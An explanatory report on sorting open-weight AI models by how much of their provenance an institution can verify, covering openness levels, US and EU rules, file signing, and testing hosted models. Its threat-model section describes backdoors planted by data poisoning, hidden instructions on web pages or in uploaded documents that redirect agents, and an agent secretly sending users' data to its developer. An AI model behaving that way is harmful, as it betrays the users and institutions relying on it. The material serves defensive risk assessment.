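# Classifying open-weight AI models by provenance for regulated use: what can and cannot be verified about training data and alignment

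## What an open-weight release contains and what a regulated user needs to know

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download. The best known are large language models, which take in text, and increasingly images and audio, and write text in reply. Developers publish open-weight models on sites such as Hugging Face, and a user with enough computing power can run them without contacting the developer.

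Banks, hospitals and insurers can run open-weight models on their own machines, but they have to answer to regulators for what the models do. That includes explaining each model's provenance, meaning who made it, from which earlier model, with what data and by what procedure. Some developers publish much more of this history than others. Classifying models by provenance means sorting them by how much of that history an outsider can check, so that an institution can decide where to use each one.

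### Weights and how training produces them

A language model does a long chain of arithmetic on numbers that stand for tokens, which are short pieces of text. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine what the arithmetic does. The Hugging Face page for *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in October 2026, lists 2.8 trillion weights. To set the weights, a developer starts from random values, has the model predict the next token in a text, measures the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The developer repeats this over trillions of tokens.

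*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually complete account of how the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American research institute, trained a model family. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text, much of it from the web. A second stage used 100 billion tokens to improve mathematics, code and question answering, and a third used 50 or 100 billion to prepare the model for long documents. These stages produced a base model, which continues a text but does not reliably follow instructions.

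The team then post-trained the model, first on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. This phase shapes much of how a model treats its users, and it includes alignment training, which is meant to make the model follow its developer's intended rules and values. Training the 32-billion-parameter version took about 56 days on up to 1,024 GPUs, with roughly 47 days for the base model and nine for post-training.

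Anyone who has the weights can also train them further, even years later, and publish the result as a new model. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of the earlier Kimi K3.

### Degrees of openness

Developers can publish the weights, the training data and the pipeline (the code and documentation for processing data and training the model) in any combination. In October 2026, *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues) sorted well-known models by which of these were published. The table gives a selection.

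| What the developer publishes | Examples |
|---|---|
| None of the three; access only through a hosted service | GPT-5, Claude, Gemini 3 |
| Weights only | Kimi K2, Qwen 3, DeepSeek V4, Llama 4, Gemma 4, Mistral Large 3 |
| Weights and pipeline | ALIA (Spain) |
| Weights and data | Zamba2 |
| Weights, pipeline, and all or most of the data | OLMo, Apertus 1.5, Pythia, SmolLM3, Nemotron 3 |

The GLM models from the Chinese company Z.ai also belong with the weights-only releases.

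A "weights only" release usually includes more than the weights. The Kimi K3.1 Pro download includes custom code that the user's machine runs to load the model, and a licence written for that model alone. Model-specific licences are common. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights*, a law firm's guide for companies, lists terms that restrict commercial use, cap volume or forbid using the model's outputs to train a competitor. Such terms are one reason "open weight" is not the same as "open source".

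Documentation varies too. DeepSeek's current models come with a full technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). For K3.1 Pro, Moonshot AI published a launch post, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, and Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, advises reading it as a launch post. It describes post-training in general terms, as reinforcement learning "across hundreds of downstream domains" with much more computing power than before.

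A fully open release includes more than the weights. With Olmo 3, Ai2 published the exact pretraining data mix, the larger pool of nine trillion tokens it was drawn from, the training code, the logs, and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). Ai2's newest release, described in *Introducing Olmicro* (30 November 2026), has five small models and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on AMD chips and released with checkpoints, data mixtures and code for every major stage.

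The group of Swiss public institutions behind Apertus goes further and publishes the charter that guided the model's alignment training, which gives outsiders a written standard to test the model against. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) counts values among the things a developer can open, alongside weights, data, code and recipes. The developers already had regulated users partly in mind for the first release, which they designed to comply with the data provisions of the EU AI Act, according to *Apertus* (2025).

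Many releases fall somewhere in between. *Motif 3* (2026) attributes about 70% of a 12.5-trillion-token corpus to public NVIDIA datasets but says its list is "not an exhaustive account", so the sources of the remaining tokens, nearly four trillion, are not fully disclosed. Even a "fully open" release may not include all its training data. Zingg and colleagues accept a release as open data if it includes most of the data or links precise enough to rebuild most of it, although the linked content can change. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 counts as fully open even though it omits data that NVIDIA has no right to redistribute. Published data may also include output from a less open model, and a model trained on another's output can inherit its traits. Apertus's alignment stage, for example, uses answers written by other models and scored partly by a model.

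An institution that insists on a fully open model gives up some capability. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that such models trail other open-weight ones, and Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reports four million downloads but weaknesses on key tasks. Scale explains part of this gap, since the largest Apertus model has 70 billion parameters, a fortieth as many as K3.1 Pro. The gap can be small between models of equal size. Olmo 3.1 Think and Alibaba's Qwen 3 both have 32 billion parameters in Ettinger and colleagues' comparison, where Olmo scored 96.2 on a mathematics test and 83.3 on a coding test, and Qwen scored 95.4 and 90.2. That difference may not matter for sorting letters or summarising claims.

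### Identity, history and behaviour

Everything a developer publishes about a model is a claim about its identity, history or behaviour. Identity claims concern whether a file is the one the developer released, history claims concern what data the developer trained the model on and how, and behaviour claims concern how the model acts. Each kind needs its own evidence, and it is easy to mistake evidence for one kind for proof of another.

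Kimi K3.1 Pro supplies all three. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that the weights appeared on Hugging Face in early November. Whether a bank's copy matches that release is a question of identity. Moonshot's benchmark scores are claims about behaviour. Maier noted at launch that nobody outside the company could check them until the weights came out. Now anyone with the hardware can rerun the public tests.

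A claim about a model's training history is harder to verify. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot cut hacking data before it released the weights, and that the company says it reduced the model's hacking skills. An outsider can test the released weights for hacking skill, but can't tell from the score what Moonshot left out of the data, because a model could reach the same score another way, such as through later training that taught it to fail hacking tasks.

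Even when two models have the same score, a user should care how each model achieved it, partly because somebody may train the model further. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that removing whole scientific fields from the training data gives fairly durable protection, whereas a few hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning can undo safeguards added afterwards. The paper leaves open whether this holds for hacking, where harmful and useful knowledge are hard to separate. Tests also cover only the inputs somebody thought to try, and a high benchmark score means little if the benchmark's questions were in the training data.

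### Why the weights do not reveal their history

A very small model shows why it is difficult to infer training data from weights. Suppose a model predicts *y* = *ax* + *b*, and training chooses the weights *a* and *b* that minimize the sum of the squared errors. A user receives the trained model, with *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, and wants to know what data produced it.

The training data could have been the points (0, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 5), or just (−3, −5) and (10, 21), all of which lie on the line *y* = 2*x* + 1. It could also have been (0, 0), (0, 2), (1, 2) and (1, 4). None of these lies on the line, but fitting them gives the same line because the errors above and below it balance. Or somebody could have typed in the 2 and the 1 without any training. All four histories produce the same file. The file does rule out some histories, since points along *y* = 5*x* would have produced different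 weights. Weights therefore contain some evidence about how they were made, which statistical tests can use, but not enough to identify a single history.

The training data doesn't determine the weights either. Suppose a second model predicts *y* = *uvx* and is trained on points along *y* = 6*x*. One run might stop at *u* = 2 and *v* = 3, and another, from a different random starting point, at *u* = 1.5 and *v* = 4. The two models give identical answers to every input, though both weights differ. A large model has far more combinations of weights that give the same answers. An auditor who repeats a published training recipe should therefore expect different weights, and the mismatch would not be evidence of dishonesty. Zingg and colleagues conclude that outsiders currently have no practical way to confirm that published weights came from the published data, even for a fully open model.

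Even a small difference in training history can be a concern for a regulated user. A few poisoned documents among billions can be enough to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The poisoned model could then pass all the same tests as a clean one.

### Who might interfere with a model

Zingg and colleagues describe four adversaries, and they differ in which part of a model's life they can reach.

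The malicious user has no access to training and works only through the model's input. They may coax the model into harmful answers or hide instructions in material that the model will read for someone else. Zingg and colleagues give the example of a vendor whose product page contains hidden text that makes shopping agents buy a more expensive item. A claimant could similarly hide instructions in a document uploaded to an insurer. This threat affects any institution whose model reads outside text. Provenance offers little protection, because a model with an impeccable history can still follow a hidden instruction. Open weights increase the risk somewhat, since an attacker can test attacks on a private copy.

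An outside poisoner can post poisoned text on websites that developers are likely to scrape, without knowing whether anyone will collect it. They can also alter a released model's weights and redistribute them under the original name, perhaps on a site that imitates the real one. A downloading institution can do most about redistribution, because it can compare the file's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, with that of the developer's original. This check works less well for legitimately modified copies, whose hashes also differ from the original's. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, across several jurisdictions, and that any party along the way can introduce harmful behaviour.

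The malicious insider works for an honest developer and has to get past its code reviews and data audits. An engineer might add poisoned alignment data so that the model writes code with security holes. The dishonest developer controls everything, including the released weights, and aims to ship a model that passes audits while acting against its users. Zingg and colleagues' example is an agent that secretly sends users' sensitive data to the company that built it.

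To a hospital downloading the model, these last two cases look much alike, and so does the case where a careless developer trained on poisoned web text. The hash matches in each case because the developer did release that file. The hospital has to rely on what it can learn about the developer, its own tests, and limits on what the model can reach. For example, an agent with no outside network connection cannot send records out of the hospital. It is unclear how often such attacks succeed in practice, and Zingg and colleagues call for more research on this.

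### Why institutions use these models anyway

Lower cost and confidentiality are two attractions of open-weight models. Cooley's lawyers describe companies turning to them as fees for the largest hosted models rise and many everyday tasks turn out not to need those larger models. Any company can host a published model, and this competition tends to push prices down. An institution can also run the model entirely on machines it controls, so patient records or account data never go to an outside provider.

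The institution also keeps the version it tested, because no supplier can withdraw or alter a file on the institution's own servers. Users of closed models have less certainty. In 2026, US export controls temporarily cut access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues cite this episode as an advantage of closed models, because OpenAI could reverse the update for everybody, whereas nobody can recall an open-weight model. An institution that finds a fault in its fixed version must itself replace or repair the model.

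Closed models are even harder to check than open-weight models, so the gaps in what outsiders can verify are not a reason to prefer a closed one. A customer who reaches a model through an API, an interface to the developer's own servers, sees only questions and answers. The customer must even trust the developer about which model it is using, since the developer could serve a different model from the one it advertises, or change it later. With open weights, the institution can verify the file, examine the model's internals, and test the exact model it will use.

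A closed supplier can offer a contract. Many hosted services come with indemnities, but Cooley's guide notes that a self-hosted open-weight model may come with none, either for copyright infringement or for inaccurate or discriminatory answers.

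## What regulators expect of an institution using a model it did not build

Few regulators have written rules specifically for open-weight models. An institution that downloads one falls under rules for purchased models, for suppliers or for AI in general. In the United States, the closest descriptions of what a bank should know about an outside model are in guidance, which regulators cannot enforce as law. The most detailed of these documents excludes generative AI. The European Union imposes binding duties concerning training data, but most fall on the developer, and open-source developers are exempt from several.

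Other laws apply whatever model an institution uses. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, for example, entitles a rejected loan applicant to the specific reasons for the rejection, even if the lender used a model that somebody else built.

### US guidance on model risk

Banks document, validate and monitor the models they rely on, a practice called model risk management. From 2011, large US banks based this work on a Federal Reserve letter known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, but it may also be relevant to smaller banks with many complex models.

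Its section on vendors covers data, parameter values and complete models that a bank gets from outside. The agencies accept that a supplier may withhold code, data or methodology that the bank would have if it had built the model itself, but they hold that the principles still apply. Sound practice includes understanding the model's "conceptual soundness, design, development data, and performance". The bank or an outside party should validate the product, and the bank should keep checking that it is accurate and fit for its purpose. A bank that customises a vendor's model should also document, justify and evaluate the changes. Fine-tuning a downloaded model on the bank's own letters would be such a change.

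A bank using an open-weight model can measure its performance directly and read much of its design from the configuration files that come with the weights. If the release includes only the weights, the bank relies mostly on what the developer chose to publish for information about the development data.

The agencies write in their guidance that for some models, interpretability measures or benchmarking against other models may be more practical than evaluating the theory behind them. When a bank has to use a model before finishing validation, they suggest limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. A bank that can't find out what data a model was trained on could reasonably do the same.

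How much work a bank should put into a model depends on the model's materiality, which combines exposure (how much of the bank's business the output affects) with purpose (what the bank uses the output for). For an immaterial model, the bank may only need to identify it, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material. The agencies also warn that even an accurate model can carry high risk if people misuse it. Suppose a bank approves a language model for summarising meetings and a loan officer starts using it to compare applicants. The weights are the same, but the earlier approval is little evidence that the model suits the new use.

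The agencies describe a model inventory as common industry practice and say that an effective one holds enough information to understand the risks of each model and of all the models together. Aggregate risk includes the risk from several models relying on the same data or methods. A bank might run five models from five suppliers, all fine-tuned from one base model, and a fault in that base model could affect all five. The bank would see the connection only if its inventory recorded which base model each one came from.

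However, SR 26-2 does not cover most uses of open-weight language models. A footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions as well as producing text) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies leave each bank to decide on suitable controls for these systems through its own risk management and governance. The guidance therefore covers a vendor's statistical credit score but not a language model that drafts the letter to the applicant. It is less clear whether the guidance covers a generative model that a bank has adapted to produce a single number, such as a probability of fraud. The output looks like the "quantitative estimates" in the agencies' definition of a model, but the footnote excludes generative models.

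Even for models in scope, the agencies write that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell lists this disclaimer among the main changes from SR 11-7, along with a narrower definition of a model and streamlined expectations for validating vendor models. Under an exception in another footnote, supervisors may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk. So a bank doesn't breach SR 26-2 just by knowing nothing about its chatbot's training data, but it could face supervisory action if the chatbot led it to break lending law.

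The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, reported that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. They do not appear to have issued it by early December 2026.

### The OCC's framework for generative and agentic systems

The OCC has since filled part of this gap for its own examiners. Its *Super Intelligence* (Bulletin 2026-54, 4 November 2026) introduced a framework for reviewing how banks use these systems in ordinary business, from credit decisions and payments to customer service. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic models because the April guidance already covers other models.

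"Super intelligence", or SI, in the title is the term the OCC now uses, following an executive order, for the technologies it used to call artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". It includes an open-weight model that sorts a bank's incoming email. The title is therefore misleading for anyone who knows the term from AI safety research, where it means a system far more capable than people.

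The framework has sixteen components and includes illustrative risk tiers. Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure grow, with technical sophistication mattering less. The OCC gives the example of a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions, which could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts.

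According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, a bank's inventory may link the limits on each use to the system's ownership, provenance, autonomy and monitoring. The bank may also consider provenance when it classifies the risk of a use, alongside factors such as whether a decision is reversible, how sensitive the data is and how well the bank can explain the result. Data governance may cover data quality, lineage (where data came from and how it changed) and representativeness, and cybersecurity controls may cover the integrity of data and models.

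These points fit an open-weight model quite well, but they are brief. Under provenance, a bank could record only "downloaded from Hugging Face, developer Alibaba", or it could record file hashes, the base model, data disclosures and ancestry test results. Both would be provenance records, but only the second would help much if a fault turned up in the base model.

For behaviour, the framework starts with what the bank allows the system to do. Before deployment, a bank may document the system's purpose, the data and systems it can reach, the actions it can take and when a person must review or suspend it. Human oversight can mean approving each output before use, or monitoring the system with the practical ability to intervene. This is narrower than a developer's claim to have aligned a model with a set of values, but easier for a bank to check because the bank sets the permissions.

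The OCC groups testing, third-party and vendor risk, documentation and auditability, and internal audit under "assurance", meaning evidence that controls continue to work. According to Morrison Foerster, the range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing may depend on how material the use is. Banks may also adapt model risk principles to a system's reliance on third-party or continuously updated models. Continuous updates are not a concern with a downloaded model, since the bank keeps a fixed copy.

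Like the April guidance, the framework creates no enforceable standards. It is a resource for examiners, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Even so, compliance departments are unlikely to ignore a public list of topics that their examiners may raise.

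### Suppliers, state examiners and insurers

In September 2026 the federal agencies also proposed replacing their 2023 guidance on how banks manage third-party risk with a shorter and less prescriptive text. Under the 2023 guidance, the agencies expect banks to keep an inventory of all third-party relationships, whereas the proposal says only that an inventory "may be useful", according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The proposal also recognises that a technology supplier may be unable to share some information a bank requests, and would let the bank decide that other factors make up for this. Banks would remain liable for what their suppliers do in regulated activities. Like the 2023 guidance, the new text would be non-binding. The 2023 guidance stands until the agencies finalise its replacement, and in mid-November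 they extended the comment period, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026).

Supplier guidance is written for banks that can question a company and negotiate a contract with it, so it fits open-weight models awkwardly. A bank that downloads Qwen or OLMo from a public website accepts a licence and may never communicate with the developer. A bank that buys support from a hosting company does have a supplier, but that company may know no more than the bank about how the developer trained the model. The proposal lets banks draw on consortia, standard-setting organisations and outside auditors, which could help several banks share the cost of examining a popular model.

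State regulators matter here because they supervise about 79% of US banks, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). On 16 September 2026 their umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, released an AI framework for examiners of state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank financial companies, according to its announcement on Targeted News Service. Pape describes the framework as a set of questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. The framework covers generative AI, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026), so it applies to systems that SR 26-2 leaves out.

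Examiners were asking about AI before either framework existed. In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) cited a Reuters report that regulators had begun raising it in routine examinations. PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026) reported that by November state regulators were making AI part of routine supervision and setting expectations for how institutions document its use. A bank may therefore have to explain an open-weight model to an examiner even though no rule prescribes what the explanation must contain.

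US insurers answer mainly to state regulators. In December 2023, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which drafts common standards for those regulators, adopted a model bulletin explaining how existing insurance law applies to AI. In states that have issued the bulletin, regulators expect an insurer to have a written programme for its AI systems that covers data lineage, quality and bias, and due diligence on third-party data and systems.

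Regulators in twelve states have also been trying out a questionnaire, the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, since March 2026. According to NAIC minutes, some states used it in examinations they had already planned and others sent it separately. States could add or change questions, so two insurers using the same model may have to answer different questions.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act treats a language model that can perform many kinds of task as a general-purpose AI model, and puts duties on the company that places it on the EU market. A direct download counts as placing it on the market, and the duties apply to companies outside the EU. The developer must:

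- keep technical documentation for regulators, covering the training process, the evaluation results, and the type and provenance of the data;
- give companies that build on the model the information they need, again including the type and provenance of the data;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for rights holders who have opted out of text and data mining;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

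A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, and publishes its weights, architecture and usage information, is exempt from the first two duties. It must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary. This is awkward for a bank that wants to build on the model, because the developer does not have to tell companies like it about the data.

Many open-weight models may not qualify for the exemption. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the licence must allow anyone to use, modify and redistribute the model, so a ban on commercial use or a cap on the number of users disqualifies the model. Several model-specific licences now in use have such terms.

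The exemption also disappears for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate is six operations per parameter per token. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, trained on at most about 6 trillion tokens, this gives

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (6 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴,

or about an eighth of the threshold. A 70-billion-parameter model would cross it after roughly 24 trillion tokens. The estimate is rougher for the many large models that use only some of their parameters for each token, where the number in use is the one to count.

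Developers above the threshold must test their models adversarially, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. Their technical documentation must also describe, where applicable, how they adapted the model, "including alignment and fine-tuning". They must give regulators this description on request, but a hospital has no right to see it.

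The public summary is therefore the main source of information about training data that the Act gives outsiders. The Commission's template, also from July 2025, covers every stage of training, including alignment. The developer lists the large public datasets it used and describes the data it licensed, scraped, collected from users or generated with other models. It also explains how it handled copyright opt-outs and illegal content, and names the top 10% of domains by amount of content scraped, with a lower requirement for small companies.

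The summary is useful but coarse, because the developer does not have to list individual works or pages and gives the amount of text only in one of three bands, the middle one running from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. A reader could learn that a model's makers scraped a certain medical website, but not whether they trained on a particular article. A correct summary could omit a few hundred poisoned pages on small domains.

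These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older ones have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. An institution can check in a few minutes whether a developer has published a summary. If a recent model has no summary, the developer may be ignoring its duties or may not be offering the model in the EU, and either is worth recording.

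Institutions have their own duties when they use AI for purposes the Act calls high-risk. Those purposes include assessing a person's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance, but not detecting fraud. An institution that uses someone else's high-risk system must follow its instructions, arrange human oversight, monitor it and keep its logs. An institution that builds a credit-scoring system around a downloaded model, and puts it into service under its own name, takes on the heavier duties of a provider. It must manage risks, document the system, make it accurate and robust, and apply data governance to the training, validation and test data, including where the data came from.

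That last duty may be the hardest for users of open-weight models to meet. A bank can document the loan records it used for fine-tuning, but it is much less clear how it could document trillions of tokens that another company collected years earlier, or how much of that history a regulator would want. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and insurance, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Someone who modifies a general-purpose model heavily enough can also become the provider of a new one.

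### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally does not regulate a hospital's use of a language model to draft routine letters. But a company that puts the same model into software for diagnosing patients is making a medical device and usually needs the FDA's permission to sell it. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that makers of AI-enabled devices explain where their development data came from and how well it represents the intended patients.

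IEC 62304, an international standard for medical software that the FDA recognises, already gives device makers a method for handling "software of unknown provenance". This category covers generally available software that was not developed for medical devices, and software without adequate development records. Open-weight models seem to fit the first description, and usually the second.

To use such a component under the standard, a manufacturer has to identify its exact version, state what the device needs from it, consider its known faults and analyse what would happen to a patient if it failed. These steps limit the harm that the component's unknown history could cause, but they do not reconstruct that history. Limiting harm may be the more realistic aim for a weights-only model.

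### Restrictions by country of origin

Some laws and government orders restrict a model because of who made it, regardless of what the developer has disclosed. The US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 directs the Department of Defense to remove from its systems any AI developed by DeepSeek or by High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it. The act also restricts contractors' use of such AI in work for the department. Texas, New York and Virginia barred DeepSeek from state government devices in early 2025, and Australia ordered its federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products. A US procurement memorandum from April 2025 is softer, telling federal agencies to use AI developed and produced in America as much as possible.

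These measures bind governments and, for defence, their contractors. They do not stop a private bank from running a Chinese model on its own machines, though the bank might need a different model for a defence contract. A public hospital on a state network would have to read its state's order closely.

Some restrictions concern the hosted service more than the weights. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the companies behind DeepSeek's chatbot to stop processing Italian users' data. That order addressed personal data going to the company, which does not happen when a hospital runs the weights offline. A ban on AI "developed by" a named company would still cover a model run locally, because the developer is the same.

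Derived models complicate such a ban. In 2025 DeepSeek published smaller models that it had made by training Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen on answers from its own R1 model. A Llama-based version has American base weights and Chinese post-training, and a supplier may sell it under a third company's name. A defence contractor has to comply even if origin is a debatable measure of risk, and it cannot tell from the supplier's name alone whether the ban covers a model.

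### The rules side by side

| Rule | Knowledge of training data | Knowledge of alignment | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 (US banks) | Understand development data, even if the vendor withholds some of it | Nothing specific; validate design and performance | No; also excludes generative and agentic AI |
| OCC Bulletin 2026-54 (US national banks) | Data lineage and quality; provenance as a factor in inventory and risk | Permitted actions, human oversight, testing | No; a resource for examiners |
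| NAIC model bulletin (US insurers) | Lineage, quality and bias; due diligence on third-party data | Nothing specific; due diligence on third-party systems | Guidance on existing insurance law |
| EU AI Act, open-source general-purpose models | Copyright policy and public summary | Data used in alignment training, within the summary | Yes, on the developer |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | The same, plus documentation of data type and provenance | Adversarial testing; description of alignment for regulators | Yes, on the developer |
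| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Origin and quality of training, validation and test data | Accuracy, robustness and human oversight | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| FDA draft guidance on AI-enabled devices | Source of development data and how well it represents patients | Nothing specific; device performance | No, though selling a device usually needs permission |
| US defence ban on DeepSeek | None; the developer's identity decides | None | Yes, on the department and its contractors |

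## Checking the file and tracing its ancestry

An institution can check fairly well whether a model's file is the one the developer released and which earlier model its weights came from. The first check is close to certain when the developer has signed the release. The second is statistical, but the evidence can be overwhelming when the institution has both sets of weights.

### Hashes and signatures

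The widely used hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a hash of 64 hexadecimal digits, and changing a single weight in a model file produces a completely different hash. No published method can find a second file with the same hash, so if a bank's copy of a model has the same hash as the developer's original, the bank can treat the files as identical.

The bank still needs a trustworthy source for the developer's hash. If the hash comes from the same web page as the file, an attacker who replaced the file could have replaced the hash too. Digital signatures address this problem. The developer computes a signature with a secret private key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check that the signature came from the holder of the private key.

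A model release usually includes several files, such as the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) for signing them together. The developer's software hashes every file, lists the hashes and signs the list. The user's software then checks the signature, hashes the files on disk and compares those hashes with the list. If the developer signed each file separately, somebody could combine genuine weights with a genuine tokenizer from another version, and every file would still pass its signature check.

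A valid signature is only useful if it belongs to the right party. With Sigstore, an open-source signing service that the standard supports, a developer can sign using an existing account, such as a company email login, without managing a long-term key. Users then specify the identity they expect the signature to have. For example, IBM's *Signature verification* page tells users of its Granite models to check for a particular IBM email address. Sigstore also records each signing in a public log that nobody can edit afterwards. Sigstore's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models* says developers should monitor this log for signatures they did not make, which could reveal that somebody has taken over their account.

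Adoption of model signing is uneven. NVIDIA signs every model in its NGC catalogue, according to its *Model Signature Verification*, while IBM still calls its signing feature experimental. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that users of public sites such as Hugging Face generally have no indication that an upload matches what the training team intended. If a model has no signature, a hospital can still hash the file when it downloads it and check the hash before each deployment. This would reveal any later change to the hospital's copy, but not tampering before the download.

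### What a matching hash does not show

A matching hash shows that two files are the same, but not how the developer trained the model or whether the model is safe. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group, recommends signing a model as soon as training ends. An insider could alter the weights before publication, and a signature made at publication would then cover the altered file.

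Developers can also sign statements about a model, for example that they trained it on a certain dataset or that it reached a certain test score. The signature proves who made the statement and that nobody has edited it since, but not that the statement is true. The Coalition for Secure AI accepts this, and suggests that users who catch a developer in a false claim should trust that developer less in future. That is reasonable when the developer has a reputation to protect, but it does little for a bank that cannot tell when a claim about training data is false.

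A mismatch is also ambiguous. Many people download quantized copies, which store the weights with fewer digits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Such a copy has a different hash even if whoever made it was honest and careful. The institution can quantize the original itself, or use the ancestry tests described below to check that the copy at least came from the right model.

### File formats

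Some weight files can run code on the computer that opens them. Older models are often saved in pickle, a general Python format for storing data. A pickle file can include function calls that Python executes while loading the file, so a malicious file could install malware before anyone runs the model.

Hugging Face's Safetensors format avoids this by storing only the numbers and a short description of how to arrange them. An institution can refuse pickle files, a rule the Coalition for Secure AI gives as an example of a deployment policy. The rule should apply to signed files too, since a signature does not make a file harmless.

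Safetensors does not protect against code that comes alongside the weights, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro's custom loading code. A hospital using such a model should review that code, use only the reviewed version, and run it on a machine without access to patient records or the internet until testing is complete. A safetensors file can still contain a model with a backdoor, because the backdoor is in the weights themselves.

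### Checking a model that someone else hosts

An institution that uses an open-weight model through a hosting company has no file to hash. The host may have quantized the model to save money, added a watermark to its output or substituted another model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) presents a way to detect such changes from the answers alone.

Their method is a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of observations could have come from the same source. The institution runs the published weights on a machine it trusts and collects several answers to each of a set of prompts. It then collects the same number from the host, using the same settings. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the answers will differ even if the models are identical. The test determines whether they differ more than chance would explain.

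To do this, Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. They average this count over pairs of answers within each set and over pairs that take one answer from each set, and then compute

difference = (average within reference set) + (average within host's set) − 2 × (average between sets).

Suppose two answers from the same set match at 12 positions on average, but two answers from different sets match at only 9. The difference is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If both sets came from the same model, all three averages would be about equal and the difference would be close to zero.

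To judge whether 6 is surprisingly large, the institution can pool the answers, divide them at random into two new sets, and recompute the difference, repeating this perhaps a thousand times. If only three of the thousand random divisions give a difference of 6 or more, the p-value is about 0.003. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the null hypothesis, that the host serves the published model, is true.

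In simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers per prompt, the test's median power (the probability of detecting a real change) was 77.4% for quantization and watermarking, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. When Gao and colleagues compared plain text, which is what most hosts return, they always detected a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B but detected an 8-bit version only 7% of the time. They always detected the substitution of a model from an unrelated family, and detected swaps between similar Llama models about three-quarters of the time. A pass is therefore good evidence against a crude substitution but only weak evidence against mild compression.

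Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints (models offered by particular hosts) in the summer of 2024 and flagged 11, including all four from Perplexity and three from Amazon. One Perplexity endpoint differed from Meta's weights about as much as an entirely different model would. The test can't distinguish deliberate cost-cutting from a mistake in the host's settings, and these services may well have changed since. The paper discloses that co-author Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the hosts that passed every test. Each audit cost less than a dollar, so an institution could afford to repeat the test every week.

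### Testing ancestry from the weights

Developers often build new models by training existing ones further, and they don't always make this clear. Cisco, the networking company, gives the example of Composer 2, a model from the coding company Cursor that was partly built on Moonshot's Kimi 2.5. A regulated user has to consider the earlier model's licence, which may restrict models built from it, as well as bans on particular developers and faults shared by several models.

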